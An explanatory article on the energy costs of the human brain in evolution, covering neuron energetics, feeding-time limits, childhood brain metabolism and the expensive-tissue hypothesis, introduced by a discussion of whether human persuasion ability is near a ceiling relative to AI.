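# Brain energy costs in human evolution and whether human social intelligence is near a ceiling

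## What would it mean for human social intelligence to be near a ceiling?

Social intelligence is skill at working out what others think, want and will do, and at influencing them. Humans have far more of it than other animals. They also have unusually large brains, which take a lot of energy to run, and biologists have long argued about why such brains evolved and why they grew no larger. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked a related question about whether humans are already about as good at persuasion as anything could be. Persuasion here means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices by communication, without force or payment.

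### The argument that people are near the limit

A common argument in online discussions of AI starts from what helped our ancestors to have children. Talking others round did. Proving theorems did not. In steps, it goes like this:

1. For a very long time, people who were better at persuading others left more descendants.
2. Skill at mathematics had little or no such effect.
3. The more a skill affects reproduction, and the longer it does so, the closer natural selection brings it to the best possible level.
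4. So people are close to the best possible persuaders and nowhere near the best possible mathematicians.
5. So AI should overtake people at mathematics long before it overtakes them at persuasion.

Some direct evidence suggests that socially influential people have more children. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, asked members of 18 camps of the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines, to name their best storytellers. Skilled storytellers had 0.53 more living children than other people, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and camp (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.96, from 324 people). The odds that someone would choose them as a future camp-mate were also roughly double. Storytelling is related to persuasion but is not the same skill, and the result is a correlation, so perhaps having more children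 to entertain makes people better at telling stories. Still, this is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim that persuaders left more descendants.

But if better storytellers really do have half a child more on average, then more skill still brings a net gain, which is slightly awkward for the conclusion that selection has already pushed human social intelligence close to its limit. The gap might persist because the skill comes from practice rather than genes, or because selection is still under way.

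### The argument from cost

The step that carries most of the weight is the one from "this skill mattered for reproduction" to "this skill is close to the best possible". Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring once all the costs are in, and brains are expensive. The opposing argument builds on that:

1. A larger brain takes more energy to run, more time to grow and more years of learning before it is much use.
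2. An animal that spends more on its brain has less left for fighting disease, surviving famine, building muscle and raising young.
3. Selection enlarges the brain only while the extra brain adds more surviving offspring than it costs.
4. So growth stops where the gain equals the cost, even if a larger brain would still make the animal more skilled.
5. The costs depend on things like food, disease and predators, which have nothing to do with how far a skilled persuader could move people.
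6. So the human level of social skill reflects a budget, and the limits of the task remain unknown.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, made a version of this case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked why evolution did not produce more intelligence if it is so useful. Shulman answered that even in recent history there seems to have been "a pretty close balance between the costs and the benefits" of more cognitive ability. One of his examples is a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If its childhood became ten times as long, only about one animal in a thousand would live to use what it had learned, however valuable that learning was.

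The argument is easier to check with symbols. Let $x$ be an animal's investment in its brain, $B(x)$ the surviving offspring it gains from that investment and $C(x)$ the offspring it loses. Selection increases $x$ as long as $B'(x) > C'(x)$ and stops at the value $x^*$ where

$$B'(x^*) = C'(x^*).$$

This is the *evolutionary stopping point*, the brain investment at which the reproductive success lost by adding one more unit equals the amount gained. Adding brain always involves some loss, so $C'(x^*)$ is positive, and $B'(x^*)$, which equals it, is positive too. Selection therefore stops favoring more brain while more would still be useful.

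Selection could still bring an animal close to the ceiling, depending on how the benefit $B$ changes as intelligence increases. If $B$ climbs steeply and then goes flat because there is nothing left to gain from being cleverer, selection would stop just short of the flat part, near the limit. If $B$ instead keeps rising gently, selection would stop well below the limit. We can't tell which curve applies just from knowing that selection favoured a skill.

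Comparisons between species suggest that costs limit brain size. Biologists usually work with *relative brain size*, which is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size (a cow's brain outweighs a rat's mostly because the cow is bigger). Species that face similar problems often differ in relative brain size, which would be unexpected if brains grew to whatever size those problems called for. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) give the example of social carnivores and anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans), which face similar cognitive demands but differ in brain size. They attribute the difference to whether a lineage can sustain the energy supply a large brain needs.

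A larger brain can also improve performance within a species. *A larger brain confers a benefit*, a study of guppies, found that larger-brained males were better at learning to find a mate. It proposed that vertebrate brains vary so much in size because each species has its own optimal balance between the energy a brain uses and the cognitive benefit it provides.

As *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* points out, most of what biologists know about energy limits on brains comes from comparing species, and species are not independent data points. If ten monkey species all inherited large brains and large groups from one ancestor, a naive analysis would count one evolutionary event ten times. A *phylogenetic comparison* uses the family tree to allow for this. A correlation between diet and brain size also doesn't show by itself why large brains evolved. *Why are there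 so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* separates the constraints on brain size, such as energy, from the reasons a large brain was useful, and warns against confusing them. A species may need a rich diet to have a large brain without having evolved that brain to find food.

### Three different limits

"Near the ceiling" can mean near at least three different limits. One is the evolutionary stopping point. Another is the *biological ceiling*, the best performance that a brain of human-type tissue could reach with a human energy supply and lifespan. A third is the *task ceiling*, the level beyond which more skill no longer improves the result, given the people, information, time and communication channel involved.

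Running illustrates the difference. In *Maximum velocity and leg-specific ground reaction force production change with radius* (Diaz, Alcantara and Grabowski, 2024), nine competitive sprinters reached an average of 9.12 metres per second on a straight track. That speed depends on training and on the legs humans evolved, so it corresponds to the evolutionary stopping point.

*Why are the fastest runners of intermediate size?* (Usherwood and Gladman, 2020) models the top speed of legged animals from the properties of muscle. A kilogram of muscle can do only a limited amount of work in one contraction. Large animals take fewer, longer strides, so each stride demands more work, and in animals heavier than a cheetah this limits top speed. The formula for this limit, scaled to a cheetah timed at 29 metres per second, is $V = 52.45\,m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is body mass in kilograms. The sprinters weighed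 74.6 kg on average, which gives about 25.6 metres per second, nearly three times as fast as they ran. The model is rough, and an upright body on two legs may never get near that speed. But muscle itself would allow much faster running, and greyhounds run about twice as fast as the fastest human.

On a flat bend with a radius of 17.2 metres, the sprinters' top speed fell by 10.0%, to 8.21 metres per second. Greyhounds and cheetahs keep their speed on bends, so the sprinters slowed because of how human legs work, not because they had reached a limit set by the track. A limit set by the track would apply to any runner. Staying on a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ takes a sideways force of $mv^2/r$, where $m$ is the runner's mass. If the surface can supply a sideways force no greater than the runner's weight, $mg$, then $v$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{gr}$, which is about 13 metres per second on this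 bend. This limit doesn't depend on the runner's mass or strength, so it would apply to a greyhound too, and the sprinters were well below it.

Suppose a negotiator wants to buy a house. The seller has a firm offer of £300,000 from someone else and will not go lower. An average buyer ends up paying £325,000. If the best human negotiators pay £302,000, they are close to the task ceiling, and a vastly more intelligent negotiator could save at most another £2,000. If they pay £318,000, it could save up to £18,000 more. Which of these is true depends on the seller and on what a buyer can find out about the seller in the time available, so we can't work it out from how the negotiator's brain evolved. The biological ceiling is a separate limit, the price that the best possible human brain would get with ideal training.

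Of these three limits, only the task ceiling applies to an AI system, which has no human metabolism or tissue. The argument that people are near the limit has a gap because its premises are about selection, which bears on the evolutionary stopping point, while its conclusion requires people to be close to the task ceiling.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. People could be far below the task ceiling at persuasion and still be harder to beat there than at mathematics, because selection raised human ability at persuasion but not at mathematics. That would be a reason to expect AI to pass people later at persuasion, but not to expect it to stop soon after passing them.

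Scott Alexander's essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives another argument against the view that human social intelligence is near a limit. Charisma seems to follow a bell curve with a few extraordinary people at the top, as sprinting has Usain Bolt. If a law of nature capped running at 15 miles per hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed and none would stand out. The best persuaders do stand out, so Alexander argues that it would be a strange coincidence if they were exactly at the limit. This seems right, but the essay adds that the cosmic speed limit is some ten million times Bolt's best, and a runner's muscles impose a much lower limit than the speed of light. The bell curve is a reason to think there is room above the best humans, but it doesn't show whether that room is large.

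### The parts of social intelligence

Social intelligence is probably not one quantity, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. Edward Thorndike, the psychologist who coined the term, used it to mean an ability to "understand and manage" other people, and understanding people is different from managing them. David Wechsler, who designed intelligence tests, considered it general intelligence applied to social situations rather than a separate ability, according to *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability*.

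Social intelligence can be divided into four parts with different ceilings. The first is *mentalising*, which means representing what another person believes, wants or intends. Its ceiling depends on how much people reveal. The second is predicting what people will do, which chance events also limit. The third is remembering relationships, such as who helped whom, who is dangerous and who has fallen out. People are far below the task ceiling here. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,950 for a hundred people and 499,500 for a thousand. An ordinary database can keep track of half a million relationships, far more than any person can. The fourth is influencing people, and its ceiling depends on how far the listener is willing to change.

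The evidence that such abilities are separate is mixed. A meta-analysis, *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, found a correlation of only 0.23 between social intelligence and emotional intelligence, so scores on one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. Unreliable tests can lower such a correlation. *Social Cognition Deficits*, a clinical review, calls the evidence for sharp distinctions inconclusive and notes that recognising an emotion may be just one step in working out what someone is thinking.

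Experiments with AI systems further separate two parts of social intelligence: mentalising, or inferring what others know and want, and persuasion. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game in which a player has to work out what someone knows and wants in order to change that person's choice. Humans scored 11% higher than o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but the model did better than humans when players were told the other person's preferences in advance. A later study with the same game, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), found that humans also beat OpenAI's o3 in the tightly controlled version with hidden preferences. In two more lifelike experiments, however, o3 persuaded people at least as well as human players did. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide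 to what current systems can infer about people. But the results still show that a persuader can succeed despite being weak at mentalising, so a ceiling on mentalising need not limit persuasion.

### What counts as superhuman persuasion

*Superhuman persuasion* means persuading reliably better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. This includes lying, since lies are communication, but not blackmail, bribes or drugs, although some people use the word "superpersuasion" to include them.

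Much of the dispute about whether superhuman persuasion is possible comes from using a far more demanding definition of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) reserved its highest risk level for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their natural interest, which it called a superhuman persuasive threat. The level below was for a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". A system somewhat better than the best human persuaders would fall between the two. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) later reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Alexander's essay warns that people hear a claim about superhuman charisma, take it to mean a godlike power to hypnotise everyone, and dismiss it, when the claim may be only that something could be a step or two more charismatic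 than Steve Jobs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two meanings are. In two of their experiments, the researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader, including world-champion debaters, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the average for AI. But of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it. The AI was superhuman at persuasion in text conversations about policy, but it was still far from being able to convince almost everyone.

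The same experiments also bear on what "under the same conditions" should mean. The AI wrote much longer replies than the debaters and wrote them almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The definition fixes the audience, the issue, the channel and the time allowed, but each persuader can write as fast as it is able to, so an AI's speed counts as part of its ability.

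## How much energy does a brain use?

An adult human brain uses roughly 20 watts, or about 400 kilocalories (kcal) a day. This is about 20% of the *resting metabolic rate*, the rate at which the body uses energy at rest, although the brain makes up only about 2% of body mass.

Other animals' brains use a smaller share of the body's energy than human brains do. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*, put the share at 20–25% for humans, 8–10% for other primates and 3–5% for most other mammals. It can be even smaller in very large animals. *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates*, which covers 42 species, gives a figure of 0.5% for the finback whale's brain and spinal cord together.

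The brain's share of energy use is high in humans because people have large brains, and gram for gram brain tissue needs about 16 times as much energy as muscle. Unusually low energy use in the rest of the body doesn't explain it. As Leonard, Snodgrass and Robertson point out, people use about as much energy at rest as any other mammal of their size.

### Where the energy goes

The brain uses most of its energy to pump ions (charged atoms). A nerve cell, or neuron, constantly pumps sodium out through its membrane and potassium in, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. To send a signal, the cell opens channels that let ions flow back through. The resulting voltage spike travels along the cell to a synapse, a junction where the cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the next neuron. The pumps then have to move the ions back across the membrane.

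So the energy used for "signalling" and for "keeping ions in balance" is largely the same energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, cites an estimate that nearly 80% of a neuron's energy goes to signalling with glutamate, the brain's main signalling chemical, and 13% to holding the voltage steady between signals. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* puts signalling at 70%, with the rest going to the resting voltage and maintenance, such as moving materials along the cell and rebuilding its internal skeleton. Estimates differ more on how the signalling energy is divided. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity*, attribute about half of the brain's energy use to the spikes, while Luppi and colleagues attribute about half to the synapses.

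A brain can't save much energy by doing less, because hard thinking uses little more than idling. Herculano-Houzel cites measurements in awake people in which looking at something raised energy production in the visual cortex by only 8–12%. Anaesthesia cuts the brain's fuel use by about 45%, but an unconscious animal can't look for food or run from a predator.

The brain's energy needs matter most in a famine. A hungry animal can burn its fat, lose muscle, stop growing and put off breeding, but its brain needs a constant supply of fuel and oxygen from the blood. In a long fast, the brain can replace much of its glucose with ketones, which the liver makes from fat, but it still needs fuel. Orangutans lose weight in months when fruit is scarce and females take in only about 1,800 kcal a day. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain needs about 180 kcal of that.

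### The cost of a neuron

A gram of human brain tissue uses about a third as much glucose as a gram of mouse brain tissue. The usual explanation was that larger brains have larger, more thinly spread neurons, and that each neuron uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel tested whether each neuron does use more energy by dividing published figures for the glucose use of six species' brains by the number of neurons in each brain. To count neurons, her group dissolves brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stains those that belong to neurons and counts a sample under a microscope.

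| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Neurons per mg | Glucose per neuron (10⁻⁹ µmol/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.416 | 71 million | 170,408 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 1.80 | 200 million | 111,060 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 5.55 | 472 million | 85,155 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 87.3 | 6.4 billion | 73,043 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 73,320 | 6.00 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 57,034 | 5.44 |

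The number of neurons rises 1,213-fold from mouse to human, and the brain's total glucose use rises 1,264-fold. Glucose use per neuron varies only by a factor of 1.4, with no trend as brains get larger. A brain's energy use is therefore roughly proportional to how many neurons it has, at about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons.

For 86 billion neurons that gives 516 kcal a day, or 25 watts, which looks a bit high. By Kleiber's law, a rule of thumb for mammals, an animal weighing $M$ kilograms uses about $70M^{0.75}$ kcal a day at rest. That is 1,694 kcal for a 70 kg person, so the brain would use 30% of the body's resting energy rather than 20%.

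Part of the gap comes from using an average for six species, since human neurons use slightly less energy than that average. Another part comes from counting 4 kcal per gram of glucose, as food labels do for carbohydrate, when burning glucose completely releases about 3.7. The brain also returns some of its glucose to the blood as lactate instead of burning it. The oxygen measurements in the same paper avoid most of these problems and give about 380 kcal a day, or 18 watts, which is 22% of the body's resting rate. So 20 watts is a reasonable round number, and the human brain probably uses closer to 4.4 kcal a day per billion neurons than 6.

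In the table, mice have more neurons per gram than people, but they also have much smaller brains. Neurons per gram fall as brains grow, and they fall faster in rodents (in proportion to brain mass raised to the power −0.367) than in primates (−0.123). If a rodent lineage doubles its brain mass, it gets about 55% more neurons, while a primate lineage gets about 84% more. This is because rodents' neurons get bigger as their brains do, so fewer fit into a gram, while primates' neurons stay about the same size on average.

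A rodent with a 1,509-gram brain would have about 13 billion neurons if the trend from mice upward continued, and people have nearly seven times as many. (Herculano-Houzel says about ten times, but the exponent she reports implies less.) Because primate brains pack neurons densely, each extra gram of brain adds a lot of neurons and raises energy use correspondingly.

The average energy use per neuron is based on only six species and combines very different cells. According to *From fossils to mind*, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, has roughly 80% of a person's neurons but uses about 10% of the brain's energy, while the cerebral cortex has roughly 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%. The average stays steady across species because the two structures gain neurons together. Herculano-Houzel's figures for the cortex alone come to about 16 kcal a day per billion neurons,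 so a species that enlarged only its cortex would need much more energy than the average suggests.

### How many hours of eating does a brain take?

Gorillas can weigh three times as much as people but have only about a third as many neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, proposed that an ape living on raw food can't find enough hours in the day to feed both a very large body and a very large brain. Their model has three equations, all in kcal per day:

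$$E_{\text{body}} = 70M^{0.75}, \qquad E_{\text{brain}} = 6N, \qquad E_{\text{in}} = 25.4\,H\,M^{0.526}$$

Here $M$ is body mass in kilograms, $N$ is the number of neurons in billions and $H$ is the hours spent feeding each day. An animal is viable if $E_{\text{in}}$ is at least $E_{\text{body}} + E_{\text{brain}}$.

A 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons who ate the way apes do would need 2,210 kcal a day, 1,694 for the body and 516 for the brain. The third equation gives an intake of about 237 kcal an hour, so this person would have to feed for 9.3 hours a day. The brain accounts for 2.2 of those hours.

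Body and brain compete for energy because intake grows with body mass to the power 0.526, while the body's needs grow with mass to the power 0.75. Beyond a certain size, a bigger animal therefore has less energy left for its brain. With eight hours of feeding, an animal can support at most 53 billion neurons, at a weight of 24 kg. At 70 kg it can support about 34 billion, at 100 kg about 12 billion, and at 115.5 kg none.

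Great apes don't seem able to sustain much more than eight hours of feeding a day, although gorillas sometimes reach ten. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that early human relatives, with 30 to 40 billion neurons, needed to feed for a little over seven hours a day, about the same as living apes. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion, would have needed more than eight. They concluded that *Homo erectus* must have been getting more energy from its food, probably by cooking it.

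The weak point is the intake equation, because nobody measured how much these animals eat in an hour. The researchers took 11 primate species, assumed that each eats exactly as much as Kleiber's law predicts it needs, and divided that amount by the feeding hours recorded in field studies. They found it remarkable that the model gave roughly the right feeding times for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, but the match is weak evidence for the model because they had used those feeding times to build it.

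Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016) make the main published criticism in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. They object that the intake equation comes from primates that eat mostly fruit and leaves, whereas early humans may have eaten much richer food. In their version of the model, a 70 kg person who gathers 500 kcal an hour can support 100 billion neurons on about six hours of foraging (they say five), even with a higher allowance for physical activity. National Geographic made a similar point when the original study came out. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which might be enough to explain why they spend so long eating, and the model can't show whether our ancestors escaped the limit by cooking or by eating more meat.

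Cornélio and colleagues also doubt that there is much of a trade-off between body size and number of neurons. By their calculation, a 110 kg gorilla that slimmed down to 100 kg could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same food. That is still a trade-off, though a small one, and it assumes that the lighter gorilla gathers food as fast as the heavier one. In the original equations, lighter gorillas gather food more slowly, and a typical gorilla that lost 10 kg could support only about six billion more neurons. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how fast apes of different sizes take in energy, which neither study measured.

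Small changes in other inputs also matter a lot. Lingam (2022), in *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, added body temperature to the model. At 37°C, a 70 kg animal that feeds for eight hours can support 34 billion neurons. At 38.3°C it can support 85 billion, about as many as a person has. Lingam presents this as a theoretical exercise, not a claim about real ancestors, but a limit that moves this much with 1.3 degrees is not precise. The model makes a reasonable case that a brain like ours would be very hard to support on an ape's diet, but it is much less convincing about exactly how many neurons an ape can have.

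### The cost peaks in childhood

Children's brains use a much larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do, but published figures disagree about how large that share is and when it peaks. The older figures come from Malcolm Holliday, who put the brain's share of resting energy at 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds. By these figures, the share is highest at birth and falls with age. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) repeats both percentages.

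In a table of Holliday's numbers reproduced by Butte, a nutrition researcher, a newborn's brain weighs 475 grams and uses 140 kcal a day, while a toddler's weighs 1,045 grams and uses 311 kcal. Both come to just under 300 kcal per kilogram a day, as does the figure for a three-month-old. Holliday was in effect multiplying brain weight by a fixed rate, so the brain's share of the body's energy use had to be highest when the brain was largest relative to the body.

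Direct measurements show that the rate changes with age. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to measure how fast tissue takes up glucose. Kuzawa and Blair describe the one published series of PET scans that runs from birth to adulthood. In it, glucose uptake per gram of cortex is about 30% below the adult rate at birth and rises to twice the adult rate by early childhood. The main reason for the high rate in childhood is probably that young children have far more synapses than adults and lose many of them as they learn. Cutting Holliday's newborn figure of 87% by 30% gives roughly 61%, which is a crude correction but probably closer to the true value.

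In 2014 the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined the PET rates with brain sizes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They had glucose data from 36 people and brain volumes from 402, according to Kazinform. They found that the brain's share of resting energy peaks at ages four to five, at 66% in boys and 65% in girls, or about 43% of all the energy a child uses in a day.

A different method gives some support to the timing of that peak. In *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain in 82 people, 42 of them aged 12 or under. Flow peaked at 5.6 years. They estimated that this corresponds to 143 grams of glucose a day, close to the 146 grams Kuzawa's group estimated for girls but well below the 167 grams for boys. The youngest children were sedated or anaesthetised, which might have changed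 their blood flow.

The size of the peak is less certain. The PET series includes only 29 children, all scanned for medical reasons, although the scans showed nothing obviously wrong. The brain also may not burn all the glucose it takes up. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a review, reports that six-year-olds' brains use only 25% more oxygen than young adults' brains, but about twice as much glucose. One possible explanation is that children's brains turn some of the glucose into new tissue, but *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* found no support for the idea that they leave more of it unburnt.

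Aronoff and colleagues mention an argument that the childhood peak could be up to 30% lower if researchers measured oxygen instead. That would reduce the 66% figure to about 46%, close to Holliday's 44%. So the peak in early childhood is much better supported than the old peak at birth, but the brain's share at age five is better stated as about half to two thirds than as exactly 66%.

Slower growth is the most obvious source of this energy. Kuzawa's group found that children gain weight most slowly at the ages when the brain's share of the body's energy is highest. In Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014), they concluded that humans evolved to grow slowly in order to free up fuel for the brain. The averages fit this explanation well, but the trade-off is harder to see in individual children. In Aronoff and colleagues' sample of 42 children, those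 with more blood flow to the brain than was typical for their age were no leaner than the rest, though the sample may be too small to show a difference.

### What would a slightly larger brain have cost?

If people had 10% more neurons, the extra 8.6 billion would use about 52 kcal a day in an adult, at 6 kcal per billion. That is the energy in half a banana, or 13 minutes of feeding at the rate in the apes' equation. This demand doesn't look impossible to meet, but the body would have to supply it every day, even during a famine, and a five-year-old might need considerably more in proportion to body size.

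Whether those 52 kcal were enough to stop brains from evolving to be larger depends on what else an ancestor could have done with the energy, and how many more surviving children they would have had as a result. We can't work this out from measurements of glucose and oxygen.

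## Did smaller guts pay for larger brains?

An animal with a bigger brain has to take in more energy or use less elsewhere in its body. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, which holds that a richer diet allowed our ancestors' guts to shrink and that the energy this saved went to the brain.

### The sum for a 65 kg person

The hypothesis tries to explain how people can have such large brains without using more energy at rest. Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* compares a 65 kg person with an average mammal of the same size. The person's brain is about 1 kg heavier and uses 14.6 watts, compared with 3.0 for the mammal's. But their basal metabolic rates (resting rates measured under stricter conditions) are about the same, so some other tissue in the person must use less energy than it would in the mammal. Rich food can't be the whole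 explanation, because it explains how people get enough energy but not why they use no more of it at rest.

Aiello gives these figures for a 65 kg man with a basal metabolic rate of 90.6 watts:

| Organ | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of basal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
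| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |

Most of these organs can't shrink much. The heart has to pump blood around the body, and the kidneys have to concentrate urine. The liver stores the glucose that the brain runs on, so a bigger brain probably needs at least as much liver. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that, to offset the energy used by a larger brain, the man would have to replace 19 kg of it, 70% of what he has, with tissue that used none. The gut has more room to vary because its size depends on diet. Digesting leaves requires a large gut with fermenting chambers, while fruit, oily seeds and meat can be digested with a much smaller one.

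To estimate how far the human gut had shrunk, Aiello and Wheeler fitted curves to data from monkeys and apes, with body mass $M$ in kilograms:

$$\text{brain (g)} = 22.4\,M^{0.72}, \qquad \text{gut (kg)} = 0.0536\,M^{0.853}$$

For a 65 kg primate these give a brain of about 450 grams and a gut of about 1.88 kg. The man's brain is therefore 850 grams heavier than expected and his gut 780 grams lighter. In watts, that is

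$$0.85 \times 11.2 \approx 9.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78 \times 12.2 \approx 9.5.$$

The missing gut saves almost exactly what the extra brain costs, about 200 kcal a day.

The match is suspiciously close, and better inputs weaken it. An adult brain probably uses closer to 20 watts than 14.6, which raises the energy use of the extra 850 grams to about 13 watts. People are also much fatter than other apes. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?* puts fat at 14 to 26% of a healthy adult's body and 3 to 10% of a chimpanzee's or bonobo's. If a fifth of the man's weight is fat, he has about as much lean tissue as a 56 kg ape, for which the curve predicts a gut of 1.65 kg. His gut is only 0.55 kg lighter than that, which saves 6.7 watts, while his extra brain tissue uses nearly 14. The smaller gut would therefore offset about half of the extra brain's energy use. The saving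 could be smaller still, since the table uses the same rate for gut and liver, and gut tissue may use less.

Aiello and Wheeler also found that, among 18 species of monkey and ape, those with large brains for their body size tended to have small guts, with a correlation of −0.69. The lar gibbon, which eats more fruit than leaves, has a larger brain and a smaller gut for its body size than the siamang, a leaf-eating gibbon. But the 18 species come from only a few families, so they amount to far fewer than 18 independent cases.

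Guts don't fossilise, but the skeletons that survive also fit the idea. *Homo ergaster*, an early form of *Homo erectus*, had a brain of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70% larger than those of the australopithecines, earlier human relatives with ape-sized brains. Its barrel-shaped chest and narrower pelvis would have left less room for a gut.

### A hundred mammals

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, looked for the same trade-off in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. Earlier researchers had often taken organ weights from old publications, but Navarrete spent more than two years dissecting fresh or frozen carcasses, a total of 191 specimens according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*.

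The team also subtracted fat from each animal's body mass, because fat can distort this kind of test. If a lean 10 kg monkey puts on 2.5 kg of fat, its brain and gut stay the same size. But by Aiello and Wheeler's curves, a 12.5 kg primate should have a brain 17% heavier and a gut 21% heavier than a 10 kg one, so both organs now look too small. In a sample that mixes fat and thin animals, this error makes relative brain size and relative gut size rise and fall together, which can hide a real trade-off. Subtracting fat should therefore have made a trade-off easier to find.

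Navarrete and colleagues found no trade-off between the brain and the gut or any other expensive organ. A correlation near −0.69 would have been easy to detect. Among the 23 primates, larger brains went with larger guts and hearts, according to National Geographic. Isler suspected that fat was still distorting the primate result. Lemurs, which have small brains for primates, can store fat in odd places such as their tails, so the team may have overestimated their lean mass. Lemurs' guts would then look too small for their body size, and because their brains are also small, this could produce a positive correlation where none exists. The primate data therefore don't show the trade-off, and they are only weak evidence that larger brains go with larger guts.

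Aiello and Wheeler replied that their hypothesis was about humans and was never meant as a rule for all mammals. They had allowed in their 1995 paper that a species could find the energy for a larger brain in other ways. This is a fair point, since a comparison of 100 mammals can't show what happened in one of them. But limiting the hypothesis to humans leaves it with much less support. The correlation across primates was one of the main reasons to think that guts mattered, and without it the case rests largely on one species, humans, having a big brain and a small gut. Humans also walk upright, cook and share food with their children for years, and any of these might have made the energy for a larger brain available.

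### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

Researchers can test whether a larger brain causes a smaller gut by breeding animals for larger brains and examining their guts. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues did this with guppies in 2013. They let pairs of fish breed, killed the parents to weigh their brains, and used the parents' relative brain size to choose which offspring to breed. After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained lines. The large-brained females were also better at learning to tell two symbols from four.

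As the hypothesis predicts, guts were 20% smaller in large-brained males than in small-brained males, and 8% smaller in large-brained females than in small-brained females. Large-brained fish also had 19% fewer offspring. Later work with guppies bred in this way found that large-brained fish didn't make up for their smaller guts by being keener to feed or digesting food better, and that the females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks.

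The guppy experiment is the best evidence that a gut can shrink because a brain grows, and it comes from selective breeding rather than from a correlation between species. It can't show that the same thing happened in primates. Fish have much lower metabolic rates, and primates have options that guppies lack, such as slowing their growth by years or getting relatives to feed their young. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

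The drop in offspring may matter more than the drop in gut size. It is a rare direct measurement of the reproductive loss that helps limit how large brains evolve to be. A laboratory tank has no predators and little need for cleverness, so the fish had fewer offspring without getting most of the benefit of a larger brain. The balance could be quite different in a wild river.

### Later tests

Evidence from other animals is mixed. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) lists support for a brain-gut trade-off in guppies, cichlid fish, and frogs and toads, but little or no support in birds, bats, primates or mammals in general. Because humans are primates, this pattern counts against the hypothesis, though it isn't obvious why warm-blooded animals should be different.

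Some newer studies use the name "expensive-tissue hypothesis" more loosely. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, published in 2023, compared rodents at different elevations. In both *Peromyscus* mice and *Otomys* rats, alpine populations had smaller brains than populations lower down. The study's proposed explanation is that oxygen and fuel are scarcer at altitude, which makes a large brain harder to maintain. That supports the idea that brains need a lot of energy, but it isn't evidence that they compete with guts in particular. The study also cites earlier work on small mammals that found no negative correlation between brain size and gut length.

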